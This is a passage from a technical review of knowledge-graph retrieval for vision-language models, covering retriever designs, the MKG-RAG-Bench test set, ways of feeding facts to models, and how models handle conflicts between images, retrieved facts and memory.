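where γ controls how sharply the weights separate. Training discards the pictures that the judge considers too close to a true match, samples eight of the others, and pushes the retriever's similarities towards the judge's weights. The retriever thus practises on look-alikes and learns how wrong each of them is. The judge itself is far from perfect. It scored a pair of images of the same entity above a pair of different entities 91% of the time, compared with 79% for EVA-CLIP.

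The training mattered more than the type of model. On Encyclopedic VQA, the untrained VLM ranked the correct article first for 7.4% of questions, EVA-CLIP for 13.3% and KBMR for 24.7%. When Xu and colleagues replaced the original retriever in five existing pipelines with KBMR and left the rest unchanged, answer accuracy rose by 4.5 to 9.3 percentage points. Those pipelines retrieve articles, not triples, but some graph systems, including mKG-RAG, also begin by finding the article.

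### Four families of retriever

Most retrievers convert the query and every stored item into vectors and rank the items by cosine similarity, the measure that VaLiK's filter also uses. For a query vector q and a triple's vector t,

similarity(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ × ‖t‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the score. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Two vectors at right angles score 0. Vectors used in practice have hundreds of numbers or more.

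Wang and colleagues divide retrievers into four types. Suppose the query is a photograph of Lalbagh Fort with the question "Which city is this fort in?"

- A text-only retriever compares words with words and ignores the photograph. It works well if something else has already supplied the name "Lalbagh Fort". Otherwise, the question matches the facts about every fort.
- A captioning retriever first has a model describe the photograph and then searches with the description. If the caption is "a brick gate in a garden", the search has lost most of what distinguishes this fort from others.
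- A fused retriever converts the photograph and the words into vectors in a shared space and combines them, in the simplest case by averaging. No caption is necessary, so visual details can influence the match directly.
- A reranking retriever makes a quick first selection and then compares the shortlisted items more carefully. It can correct the order of the shortlist but can't recover anything that the first selection left out.

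Ma and colleagues' method belongs to the last family. It scores each section of a candidate article as

score = α × identification + β × visual similarity + γ × text relevance

Identification is the VLM's confidence that the article is about the thing in the picture, and text relevance measures how well the section fits the question. On Encyclopedic VQA, the weights were 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Setting all three to 1 reduced the share of questions for which the correct article came first from 35.5% to 34.9%, so the result didn't depend on careful tuning.

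Separating the two judgments also seems to help in choosing the right section. EchoSight, an earlier system, trains one reranker to judge pictures and text together. On questions where both systems identified the right entity, Ma and colleagues' method scored 88.2% and EchoSight 79.6%, apparently because EchoSight more often picked a section that matched the picture but lacked the answer.

### From ten articles to a subgraph in mKG-RAG

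The mKG-RAG system of Yuan and colleagues has a separate graph for each of up to 2 million articles. Searching every entity and relation in these graphs would be slow and return many accidental matches, so the system narrows the search in stages.

1. Its retriever turns the photograph and the question into one vector and compares it with a vector for each article, which also combines text and images. The system keeps the ten most similar articles.

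2. It joins the graphs of those ten articles into a temporary graph for this question.

3. The retriever compares the query with every entity and relation in the temporary graph, including any image regions attached to them. The ten best matches form a first subgraph.

4. The system looks at the neighbours one hop away from that subgraph and adds those whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold.

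5. It gives the VLM the resulting subgraph together with the text passages from which the entities and relations came.

The fourth step is meant to recover facts that the question needs but doesn't closely resemble. Suppose a visitor photographs Lalbagh Fort and asks, "This fort stands in the capital of which country?" To keep the example short, suppose the system first selects only the entity "Lalbagh Fort" and the relation (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka), so the first subgraph contains the fort and Dhaka. The similarity scores below and the threshold of 0.50 are invented.

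| Neighbour | Reached from | Invented similarity | Added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Dhaka | 0.58 | Yes |
| Mughal Bengal | Dhaka | 0.54 | Yes |
| Tomb of Bibi Pari | Lalbagh Fort | 0.41 | No |
| Buriganga River | Dhaka | 0.29 | No |

The expansion adds the answer, Bangladesh, but also the state that once had Dhaka as its capital. A threshold of 0.56 would keep only Bangladesh, while 0.60 would remove it too. The best threshold for this question may be wrong for another. The first selection also matters, because if it had contained the fort but not its relation to Dhaka, a single hop could have reached Dhaka but not Bangladesh.

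In Yuan and colleagues' tests, removing the expansion lowered answer accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on Encyclopedic VQA and 0.4 on InfoSeek. The effect may be small partly because the passages supplied with the subgraph often already contain the neighbouring facts.

### How mKG-RAG's retriever learns

Retrieval with ordinary image-and-text encoders favours similar content, so a question about who designed a fort may retrieve a passage that describes the fort at length but never mentions its designer. Yuan and colleagues trained their retriever to minimise two losses on 221,000 questions from Encyclopedic VQA. Each question came with the passage that answers it and that passage's image, or a blank image if there was none.

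The first deals with grammar. Questions and the sentences that answer them have different forms, which makes their vectors less similar. A language model therefore rewrites each training question q as a statement s. "Which city is this fort in?" might become "This fort is in a city." A small network inside the retriever learns to give the question nearly the same representation as the statement. If Z_q and Z_s are the representations of the question and the statement, each combined with the query image I, the loss is

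L_KL = D_KL( p(Z_q | I, q) ‖ p(Z_s | I, s) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The language model is needed only during training. Afterwards, the small network makes the adjustment without rewriting the question.

The second loss is contrastive, which means that it pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. For a question with correct evidence Z_e, in a batch of B items of evidence Z₁ to Z_B, it is

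L_con = −log [ exp(sim(Z_q, Z_e) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(Z_q, Zₖ) / τ) ]

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the question is much more similar to its own evidence than to the other evidence in the batch. The temperature τ sets how heavily the loss penalises wrong evidence that closely matches the question. The total loss is L_con + α × L_KL, with α = 2 and 64 pairs in each batch. Most of the other evidence in a batch is about unrelated subjects, so this training includes less wrong evidence that is hard to tell from the right evidence than KBMR's does.

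The table shows how often the correct article was among the first results.

| Retriever | Encyclopedic VQA, recall@1 | Encyclopedic VQA, recall@10 | InfoSeek, recall@1 | InfoSeek, recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, question to article text | 2.0% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| CLIP, photograph to article pictures | 11.2% | 36.2% | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| mKG-RAG's retriever | 18.9% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 78.0% |

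Because the temporary graph comes from the first ten articles, it lacks the correct article's graph for 53.8% of Encyclopedic VQA questions, and later steps cannot recover it. InfoSeek is easier partly because its collection has 100,000 articles instead of 2 million. The improvement on InfoSeek is still encouraging, since the retriever was trained only on Encyclopedic VQA questions.

KBMR's recall@10 is somewhat higher, at 52.4% and 79.6%, but the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Both papers also tested a CLIP model of the same size on InfoSeek by matching images, and Yuan and colleagues found a recall@10 of 70.9%, while Xu and colleagues found 42.7%. Such a large difference for nearly the same retriever must come mainly from the set-up, such as image resolution or which pictures each group indexed.

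Retrieval also adds computing time. If answering without retrieval takes 1 unit of time, mKG-RAG takes 1.87 units to find articles, 1.12 to search the graph and 2.13 to answer from the longer input.

### Following a path with VISPATH

Scoring each neighbour by its similarity to the question works less well as the number of hops grows, because an entity three hops away may have nothing obvious in common with the question. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that mKG-RAG gains less on two-hop questions and suggest that it lacks a way to break a question into parts.

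*VISPATH* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches one hop at a time and consults the image again before each hop. One example is a photograph of the Government Museum in Chandigarh, India, with a question that asks for a town twinned with the birthplace of the building's architect. The path runs from the museum to its architect, Le Corbusier, then to his birthplace, La Chaux-de-Fonds, and finally to Frameries, one of that town's twins.

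VISPATH first has to find the museum in the graph. A language model picks out the noun that refers to the image ("building"), a VLM names the object, and a text search finds entries with similar names. A language model ranks these candidates. The system then checks whether each candidate e has a relation that could begin to answer the question Q:

s(e) = the highest similarity(r, Q) over all relations r that lead out of e

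A lower-ranked candidate takes first place if it beats the top candidate by more than a small margin, which starts at 0.05. For this question, a candidate with an "architect" relation would beat one without it. The check can rule out an entry of the wrong kind, but it helps much less in choosing between two buildings that both have an architect in the graph.

On ReasonVQA, a set of questions about photographs, the first candidate entry was correct 24.1% of the time. VISPATH's full procedure chose the correct entry 42.7% of the time with the same VLM and 57.2% with a different one.

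From the starting entity, the system repeats four operations:

1. The VLM looks at the image, the question and the paths so far, and writes a short description of what the next hop should find.

2. The system compares that description with each outgoing relation and the entity it leads to, and keeps the 30 best matches for each current endpoint.

3. It scores each complete path against the question, the description and an outline of the reasoning, such as "architect, then place of birth". A language model then keeps at most three paths.

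4. The VLM judges whether the evidence is sufficient to answer. If it is, and the search has reached the expected number of hops, the system answers. Otherwise, it makes another hop, up to a default limit of three.

The first operation is useful when the question depends on a detail in the picture. Suppose someone asks which league the team on a footballer's shirt plays in. The graph may list several clubs for that player, and only the badge shows which club the question is about.

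VISPATH correctly answered 64.5% of 2,000 new questions that require two to four hops through Wikidata, compared with 58.3% for GPT-5.4 without a graph and 54.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the VLM that VISPATH uses. Accuracy fell to 56.2% without the check on the starting entity and to 59.0% without the description before each hop. VISPATH took 53 seconds per question, while a VLM alone took about 5.

Some of these correct answers can't have come from following the right path. On ReasonVQA, the system scored 68.0%, although the standard version found the exact starting entry for only 42.7% of questions. It also scored 57.0% on four-hop questions while limited to three hops. The VLM may have known some answers already, as GPT-4o alone scored 47.0% on the four-hop questions. The marking was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if its text vector had a similarity of at least 0.3 to the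 reference answer's. A wrong answer of the right kind, such as another Swiss town, might well reach that. The comparisons between systems are still informative because all of them were marked the same way, but the percentages probably overstate how often VISPATH found a sound chain of facts.

### MKG-RAG-Bench: hiding part of a triple

Final answers are therefore a poor guide to what a retriever found. Wang and colleagues' test set, MKG-RAG-Bench, scores retrieval and answering separately, using two existing graphs. MarKG covers general knowledge and has 11,292 entities with 76,424 linked images. MedMKG links chest X-rays to medical concepts from UMLS. It is the graph that lowered scores when Wang and colleagues tried it on existing medical questions.

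Wang and colleagues made the new questions from the graphs themselves:

1. GPT-5 removed triples that wouldn't lead to a useful question, such as (Sun, is a, star). This left 25,517 triples in the general graph and 18,468 in the medical one.

2. A program hid either the relation or the tail entity of each remaining triple. From (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), for example, it could hide "Paris". It never hid the head entity, which anchors the question.

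3. GPT-5 wrote a question that asks for the hidden part. If the head entity had a picture, the question referred to the picture and left out the name: "Which city is the landmark in the image located in?"

4. To prevent retrievers from simply matching identical files, a program altered each question's picture. It cropped, rotated or recoloured the picture, or replaced it with another one of the same entity.

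The hidden part is the reference answer, and the retriever has to find the original triple. Some questions have several answers. For example, the answers to a question about which international bodies Antigua and Barbuda belongs to include the United Nations, the Commonwealth and the World Trade Organization. The test set contains 6,115 general questions, about 30% of them with an image, and 599 medical questions, about 43% with an image.

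This design guarantees that the graph contains the answer, so a retrieval failure can't be due to a missing fact. It also makes the test easier than real use, where nobody writes questions to fit the graph. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of GPT-5's decisions about which triples to keep.

Wang and colleagues then compared the four families of retriever without training any of them. All used the same small CLIP model, and the captioning retriever also used BLIP, a captioning model from 2022. GPT-5 received the five highest-ranked triples. The next table covers only the questions with images. An exact match means GPT-5's answer was the same as a reference answer.

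| Retriever | General: recall@5 among triples with images | General: recall@5 among all triples | General: exact match | Medical: recall@5 among all triples | Medical: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.5% | – | 2.0% |
| Five random triples | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Text-only | 11.1% | 6.2% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Captioning | 6.7% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
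| Fused | 65.5% | 64.1% | 17.6% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Reranking | 34.3% | 33.8% | 11.1% | 8.6% | 8.1% |

GPT-5 chose its answers here with all the triples available to the retriever. On the general graph, the fused retriever did best by a wide margin, and the captioning retriever did worse than random triples. BLIP's captions tend to be generic, and a newer VLM that can name landmarks might do much better, so the result is stronger evidence against weak captions than against captioning itself. The fused retriever's 65.5% may also overstate its ability, because three of the four ways of altering a picture keep the same photograph, and the retriever could sometimes recognise the photograph instead of the entity. Recall is much lower on Encyclopedic VQA, where the photographs are independent of the articles.

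GPT-5's answers improved less than retrieval did. With the fused retriever, exact matches rose by 12.1 percentage points, but a rise about a fifth as large also appeared with random triples. Exact matching is strict, especially when the hidden part is a relation that people could word in several ways. When any response containing a reference answer counted as correct, GPT-5 scored 16.2% without retrieval and 36.4% with the fused retriever.

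On medical questions, the graph's facts helped when the question named the subject, but the retrievers could rarely find the right entry from an X-ray. For text-only questions, every family except random selection reached a recall@5 of about 47%, and GPT-5's exact matches rose from 0.9% to between 21% and 23%. For questions with an X-ray, the best recall@5 was 8.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that chest X-rays look too much alike for a general-purpose encoder to tell apart. Reranking helped most, but it gave only 21 correct answers out of about 258 (8.1%).

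When the retrievers could choose from triples with images as well as textual ones, their results for text questions barely changed, because textual triples still filled the top places. The fused and reranking retrievers handled images better than the text-only one but were slower. For image questions, they processed about a fifth as many queries per second as the text-only retriever on the general graph and about a ninth as many on the medical graph.

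### When retrieval does more good than harm

Retrieval can lower accuracy, because a VLM that would have answered correctly may follow a wrong fact instead. Whether it helps overall depends on four quantities:

- r is the probability that the right facts arrive.
- a is the VLM's accuracy when they do.
- b is its accuracy when wrong facts arrive.
- c is its accuracy with no retrieval.

A share r of the questions comes with the right facts and the remaining 1 − r with wrong ones, so accuracy with retrieval is ra + (1 − r)b. Retrieval helps only if

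ra + (1 − r)b > c

Subtracting b from both sides gives r(a − b) > c − b. As long as right facts are better than wrong ones, so that a is greater than b, the condition becomes

r > (c − b) / (a − b)

Ma and colleagues' results supply realistic values for a and b. On a subset of Encyclopedic VQA questions that the correct article can answer, their system scored an average of 87.4% when it had identified the right entity and 25.5% when it hadn't. Suppose a VLM could answer half of such questions without help, so that c is 50%. This last figure is an assumption. The break-even point is then

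r = (0.500 − 0.255) / (0.874 − 0.255) ≈ 0.40

The system put the correct article first for 35.5% of all Encyclopedic VQA questions. At that rate, the VLM's accuracy with retrieval would be about 47.5% (0.355 × 0.874 + 0.645 × 0.255), slightly lower than without retrieval. If the correct article came first 60% of the time, accuracy would rise to about 63%.

Even inaccurate retrieval may do little harm to a weaker VLM. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.2% on the full Encyclopedic VQA test set without retrieval, which is below the 25.5% for wrong entities, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions. As VLMs learn more facts, c rises and a retriever has to be more accurate to help. Retrieval should still be useful for obscure subjects, where c stays low, provided that the system can recognise them.

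The value of b depends on how readily the VLM follows bad evidence. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested VLMs that answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly with clean inputs. With adverse inputs, including wrong or noisy retrieved text and degraded images, accuracy fell to between 41.3% and 59.9%. The degraded images account for part of that drop, so it doesn't measure b directly. In the example above, lowering b from 25.5% to 10% would raise the break-even point from 40% to 52%.

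These values also change with the retriever. A better retriever may find the right facts for more questions, but the added questions may be harder to answer even with those facts, which would lower a. Designers therefore need to measure all four quantities on the same questions, and again whenever they replace the retriever or the VLM.

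## Giving the facts to the model, and what happens when they conflict with the image

Once a retriever finds a subgraph, the system has to pass it to the VLM in a form it can use. Most systems write the facts into the prompt as text, while others convert them into vectors and feed those into the network. With either method, the VLM may still ignore a correct fact or rely on a wrong one.

### Four ways to supply the facts

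| Route | Input | Operation | What the language model receives | Training | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples as text | Retrieved triples | A program writes them out as phrases | More text in the prompt | None | A few tokens per triple |
| Triples with passages | Triples and the passages they came from | A program adds both to the prompt | Much more text in the prompt | Optional, but helpful | A longer prompt |
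| Graph encoder | Retrieved subgraph | A small network turns entities into vectors | Extra tokens beside the image and text | Encoder and adapters | One more network to train and run |
| Gated fusion | Encoded facts and the model's internal vectors | Attention selects facts and a gate scales them | Altered internal vectors | Attention layers and gate | Training, plus extra computation in each layer that uses it |

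The simplest way to give the model a fact is to turn a triple such as (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka) into the sentence "Lalbagh Fort is located in Dhaka" and include it with the question. A program can also format the triples as a tree or a bulleted list. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so Wang and colleagues could use it with GPT-5. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multimodal Reasoning with Multimodal Knowledge Graph* that a sequence of sentences doesn't capture the graph's structure well and that irrelevant triples distract the model.

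Because triples leave out dates and qualifications, Yuan and colleagues' mKG-RAG system also gives the model the source passages. A VLM can use this input without further training, but fine-tuning raised its accuracy on Encyclopedic VQA from 26.1% to 36.3%. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

When Yuan and colleagues replaced the graph search with a passage search, the fine-tuned system's accuracy fell to 28.2%. The drop can't be attributed to the format alone, because the passage search used the question and a caption of the photograph, while the graph search used their specially trained retriever. With the graph, mKG-RAG took only 14% longer than a passage-only system.

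Lee and colleagues tried to preserve the graph's structure in an early system called MR-MKG, which works in four steps:

1. It retrieves 10 or 20 triples from an existing multimodal graph, and CLIP turns each entity and relation into a vector.

2. A relation graph attention network updates each entity's vector using its neighbours and the relations that connect them. The vector for "Lalbagh Fort" would then reflect its link to Dhaka.

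3. An adapter converts the results into the format of the language model's word vectors. An attention step then mixes them to suit the question:

   K′ = softmax(T Kᵀ / √d) K

K holds the converted entity vectors, T holds the vectors for the question's tokens, and d is the length of each vector. T Kᵀ scores every token against every entity, and softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. K′ therefore contains one mix of entities for each question token, however many triples the system retrieved. In some settings, the image's vectors replace T.

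4. The language model processes K′, the image tokens and the question as one sequence.

Training changes only the added parts, which are about 2.25% of the language model's size. On ScienceQA, an 11-billion-parameter model scored 86.1% without a graph, 91.7% with a text graph and 92.2% with a multimodal one, which further training raised to 92.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from textual facts. Accuracy fell when the system retrieved more than about 20 triples. These comparisons don't show whether the encoder works better than writing the same triples into the prompt. Liu and colleagues later got no benefit from the same graph on ScienceQA with a different model and method, so the gain must depend on more than the graph's contents.

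### Gated fusion

Gated fusion adds evidence to the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes in its layers as it produces each token. *V-LUMEN* (2026) and *Key-Gram* (2026) do this with retrieved memories that don't come from knowledge graphs. *ConvCue* (2026) gives a complete formula for a related task, which is to combine image features from two encoders before they reach the language model. Adapted to retrieved facts, the formula is

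H′ = LN(H + g ⊙ A), where A = MHA(H, F, F) and g = σ(a)

- H contains the hidden states, with one row of d numbers for each token.
- F contains the encoded facts, with one row for each fact.
- MHA is multi-head attention. It compares each row of H with every fact and returns a weighted mix of the facts, using several sets of comparisons in parallel.
- A is the result of that attention step and has the same shape as H.
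- a is a list of d numbers that the model learns in training.
- σ is the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts each number in a to a value between 0 and 1. These values form the gate, g.
- ⊙ multiplies each column of A by the matching value in the gate.
- LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each row to a standard average and spread.
- H′ contains the updated hidden states.

A gate value of 0.02 lets through 2% of the evidence in that column. ConvCue's gate is the same for every input, so it can't close when a particular fact is irrelevant. V-LUMEN calculates its gate from the current hidden state, and Key-Gram's gate depends on how relevant the memory is to each part of the image. Neither gate measures whether a fact is true, so a wrong date for the right building can still get through when the question is about the building's age.

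Medical researchers use the method too. Zou and Yin (2025), in *Alignment, Mining and Fusion*, use gated attention to select from a list of possible answers. They warn that UMLS graphs cover all of medicine, while a question may concern a single organ. Wu, Ai and Wu (2026), in *HalluciGuard-eye*, use gated fusion in a system with a graph of eye diseases.

### When the facts, the image and the model's memory disagree

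Three situations matter most for retrieval:

- **The image is right and the graph's facts are wrong or irrelevant.** The retriever mistakes Lalbagh Fort for the Red Fort and supplies facts about Delhi. The VLM should disregard them.
- **The graph is right and the model's memory is wrong.** The graph dates the start of construction to 1678, but the VLM learned 1578 in training. It should follow the graph.
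- **The model ignores correct evidence.** The prompt contains 1678 and the VLM answers 1578 anyway.

A VLM that always follows retrieved text will repeat errors in that text, such as placing Lalbagh Fort in Delhi, but retrieval is useless if the VLM always relies on what it learned in training. It is better for the VLM to use the image for what is visible and the graph for other facts. This works only if it can determine whether those facts are about the thing in the picture.

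Sources can also contradict each other. In one test in *SegSub* (2025), two images conflict, making the question unanswerable, and the only correct response is a special token for requesting more information.

Images can override a model's memory as well. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) asked VLMs to complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the" while showing images that contradicted the usual answer (here, "moon"). The share of usual answers fell to 27% for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3.

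### How often added text spoils a right answer

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, counted how many answers changed when they gave VLMs relevant documents.

| Images | VLM | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | MedGemma-4B | 63.8% | 66.3% | 13.6% | 28.0% |
| People at work | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.9% | 84.3% | 5.4% | 26.6% |
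| Aerial and satellite images | SkySenseGPT-7B | 68.9% | 65.7% | 24.8% | 44.7% |

Jung and Wang say that even perfectly accurate text can cause this problem. However, for the X-rays and aerial images, they supplied one correct document with four distractors, which probably caused some of the losses. Their test with photographs of people at work is cleaner. They gave the VLM a gender-neutral encyclopedia introduction to the person's profession and checked whether the pronouns in its answer matched the person in the photograph. Some answers that had been right without the introduction changed to pronouns that fit stereotypes about the profession.

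At the rates for aerial images, the documents would help only a VLM that scored below about 64% without them, because a more accurate VLM has more right answers that the documents could turn wrong.

*CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with ordinary retrieval. On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, retrieved passages corrected 16.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and changed 10.5% from right to wrong. The second figure is probably a share of the initially correct answers, since accuracy on the full validation set rose by 18.1 percentage points.

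Adding more passages can lower accuracy. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek with passages that CLIP retrieved. Accuracy was 8.0% without retrieval, 24.2% with one passage, 15.7% with three and 9.9% with five. With five passages chosen for their relevance, accuracy was 40.5%, so the extra length alone explains little of the fall.

### Why added text draws a model away from the image

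In most VLMs, image and text tokens compete for attention, the operation that determines how much each token contributes to the next one. If Eᵢ is the model's score for token i, the token's share of attention is

Aᵢ = exp(Eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ)

The attention shares add up to 1, so every added token takes some attention from the others. Suppose an image has 256 tokens, the question and instructions have 50, and all the scores are equal. The image then receives 256/306 of the attention, or 84%. Adding 1,000 tokens of passages reduces this to 20%, while adding two triples of 15 tokens each reduces it only to 76%. Real scores are not equal, but this suggests that a few triples should take less attention from the image than several passages would.

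When Zhao and colleagues gave models relevant passages for OK-VQA questions, attention to the image fell by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. Some of the remaining attention shifted from the relevant part of the image to the background. Jung and Wang also found that attention spread more thinly across the image.

It is less clear that this loss of attention to the image causes the wrong answers. Jung and Wang found it whether the answer was right or wrong. They conclude that many right answers are luck, because the VLM tends to copy from the end of the text and the answer is sometimes there. Accuracy was indeed highest when the evidence was in the last fifth of the document. But their finding also fits a simpler explanation, in which longer prompts always reduce attention to the image and something else determines which answers fail.

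Changing the attention directly is a better test. Jung and Wang's method, BAIR, first runs the VLM without documents and records M, the image's share of attention. After adding the documents, it calculates how much to raise every image score to restore that share:

α = log(M / (1 − M)) + log Σ exp(E_text) − log Σ exp(E_image)

In the example above, α is log 21, or about 3.0, which returns the image's share to 84%. BAIR also restores the focus within the image and lowers unusually high scores for text near either end of the prompt. It works without training but requires the extra run and a setting that depends on the task.

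BAIR reduced the share of right answers lost on X-rays from 13.6% to 8.4% and raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.3%, but the VLM also corrected fewer of its wrong answers. On aerial images, BAIR raised accuracy only to 66.3%, below the 68.9% reached without documents. An existing method that shortens the prompt by removing irrelevant text reached 70.0%. This result favours compact evidence, although neither experiment used triples.

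Zhao and colleagues identify another problem, the order of the prompt. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so if the documents follow the question, the model processes the question without them. Their method, MAD-RAG, puts one copy of the question after the image and another after the documents, then mixes the results of attention from the two copies:

O = α × O_image + (1 − α) × O_documents

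O_image comes from the copy of the question beside the image, O_documents comes from the copy after the documents, and α is usually 0.5. On OK-VQA, repeating the question alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 65.5% to 69.7%, and mixing O_image and O_documents raised it further to 70.2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repetition barely helped, and the full method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 64.9%. MAD-RAG took about 10% longer than ordinary retrieval.

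### When the model ignores correct evidence

Late recognition of entities in images may explain why VLMs sometimes answer from memory when the prompt contradicts what they remember. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that when text names an entity, a VLM can detect the conflict and suppress the early layers that recall facts. When an image shows the entity, the model identifies it too late to do this. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar delay, but step-by-step reasoning helped most of their models and had little effect in the 2026 study.

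An, Nie and colleagues measured how often a model relies on its memory even when every passage it receives contains the answer (*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation*, AAAI 2026). On multiple-choice questions from InfoSeek, LLaVA-1.5 scored 39.2% without a passage and 65.5% with one, but by their measure it still relied on its memory 46.9% of the time. Hong and colleagues found a similar limit with a different model, which answered only 55.3% of InfoSeek questions correctly when they placed the right section among three passages.

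An and colleagues' remedy, KCM, requires no training. It makes four changes while the VLM is answering:

1. It compares how much attention each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, gives to an average image token and an average passage token. If β is the first amount divided by the second, KCM divides the head's image scores by β when β is above 1. When β is below 1, it divides the passage scores by β, which increases them.

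2. It switches off a random 30% of the neurons in the last feed-forward layer, because such layers store much of a model's factual memory.

3. It strengthens the passage's effect on the next word. A model gives every possible next word a score, or logit. KCM adds the logits computed at each passage token to the usual ones:

   l_c = l_usual + Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ) × lᵢ

   Here dᵢ is the distance from passage token i to the end of the prompt.

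4. It combines the result with l_p, the logits from the unmodified model without a passage:

   l = (1 + H_p) × l_c + (1 + H_c) × l_p

H_p is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions without the passage, and H_c is the entropy with it. The passage counts for more when the model is unsure without it, because H_p is then large.

The weights in the third change shrink so quickly with distance from the end of the passage that only the last few tokens have much effect. A token one place from the end has a weight of 0.37, and a token ten places away has 0.00005.

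An and colleagues tested KCM on seven question sets with four VLMs from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. The retrieved text came from Wikipedia. This table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5.

| Questions | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Best other method | KCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek, human-written | 6.3% | 7.7% | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| InfoSeek, validation | 6.7% | 19.8% | 22.2% | 23.6% |
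| InfoSeek, multiple choice | 39.2% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| ViQuAE, multiple choice | 51.1% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| OK-VQA | 45.1% | 46.2% | 57.8% | 60.9% |
| A-OKVQA | 43.2% | 44.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% |
| Encyclopedic VQA | 5.3% | 19.1% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

KCM beat every other method in the table, but some of its gains may have little to do with knowledge conflict. On OK-VQA, every competing method also beat ordinary retrieval by at least 8.8 percentage points, so all the methods may share a simpler advantage, such as excluding very unlikely words. On the multiple-choice InfoSeek questions, KCM scored 44.9%, 5.7 points better than no retrieval, with passages that contained the answer only 10.6% of the time. That gain is larger than one would expect from so few useful passages. With correct passages, KCM reached 71.2%, so the VLM still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong even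 when the answer was in the prompt.

### More attention to the image, or less?

KCM shifts the model's attention from the image to the retrieved text, while BAIR and MAD-RAG shift it back to the image. Zhao and colleagues tested ALFAR, a related method by An and colleagues that also shifts attention to the text. On InfoSeek with relevant passages, ALFAR lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 38.7% but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 45.7% to 48.1%. With MAD-RAG, LLaVA reached 50.2% and Qwen reached 48.4%.

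The best balance between the image and the supplied facts probably depends on how much the answer relies on the image. Experiments in *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) support this. Forcing models to attend to example images in their prompts lowered performance when the images added little information and raised it when they added a lot.

Hong and colleagues instead have the VLM compare the evidence with the picture. Their system, CC-VQA, first prompts the VLM to write its own answer and background knowledge. The VLM then describes which visible features support the claims in this text and in each retrieved passage. If the texts name different mushrooms, for instance, it might point to the shape of the stem. The system adds a summary of the disagreements to the final prompt and reduces the influence of sentences that are less related to the question.

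On 10,000 InfoSeek questions, the comparison raised accuracy from 41.4% to 43.3%, and the full system reached 45.0%. CC-VQA lowered the share of spoiled answers from 10.5% to 7.7% and raised the share of corrected ones from 16.8% to 18.6%. It needs several extra calls to the VLM for each question.

This approach may work less well with a graph. Hong and colleagues rely on passages often mentioning colours, shapes and positions, which the VLM can look for in the picture. The triple (Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka) contains no such details. Triples may therefore distract a VLM less than passages do but be harder for it to check, unless the graph also supplies reference images or visual descriptions. The experiments on retrieval and conflict described here used documents, so they don't show whether this is true. Only the results for MR-MKG and mKG-RAG come from graphs.

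### Training with bad evidence

If all the evidence in a VLM's training is correct, copying it always works, so the training doesn't teach the model to reject bad evidence. Developers can mix in irrelevant material so that copying sometimes fails. Jingyuan Qi and colleagues trained a system called RoRA-VLM this way in 2024. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, it scored 25.1% on InfoSeek's unseen questions and 27.3% on its unseen entities. Wiki-LLaVA, another fine-tuned system with the same language model but a different retriever, scored 30.1% and 27.8%. These figures show no clear benefit from adding irrelevant material, though the difference in retrievers could be obscuring one.

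Other developers train the VLM to filter what it receives. ReflectiVA trains it to produce special tokens that assess the retrieved material, and Wiki-PRF uses reinforcement learning to select the useful parts. ReflectiVA scored 40.1% on InfoSeek and Wiki-PRF scored 42.8%, while CC-VQA scored 45.1% without training. These scores don't isolate the effect of training, because the systems also use different language models. All three also retrieve documents rather than graphs. Measuring the effect of noisy training on a graph system would require training two copies of one VLM, one with clean triples and one with some wrong triples included, and testing both on the same retrieved subgraphs.

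## Checking a draft answer against the graph

A system can also use a graph after the VLM has drafted an answer. It looks up the draft's claims, then corrects the draft, chooses a different one or declines to answer. Lookup can be easier at this stage because a draft usually contains names that a question such as "Who designed this building?" lacks.

### Four steps and their failures

Suppose a VLM describes a photograph as "Lalbagh Fort in Dhaka, begun in 1578, with a mosque and formal gardens". The graph gives the year as 1678 and lists the mosque, but has nothing about gardens.

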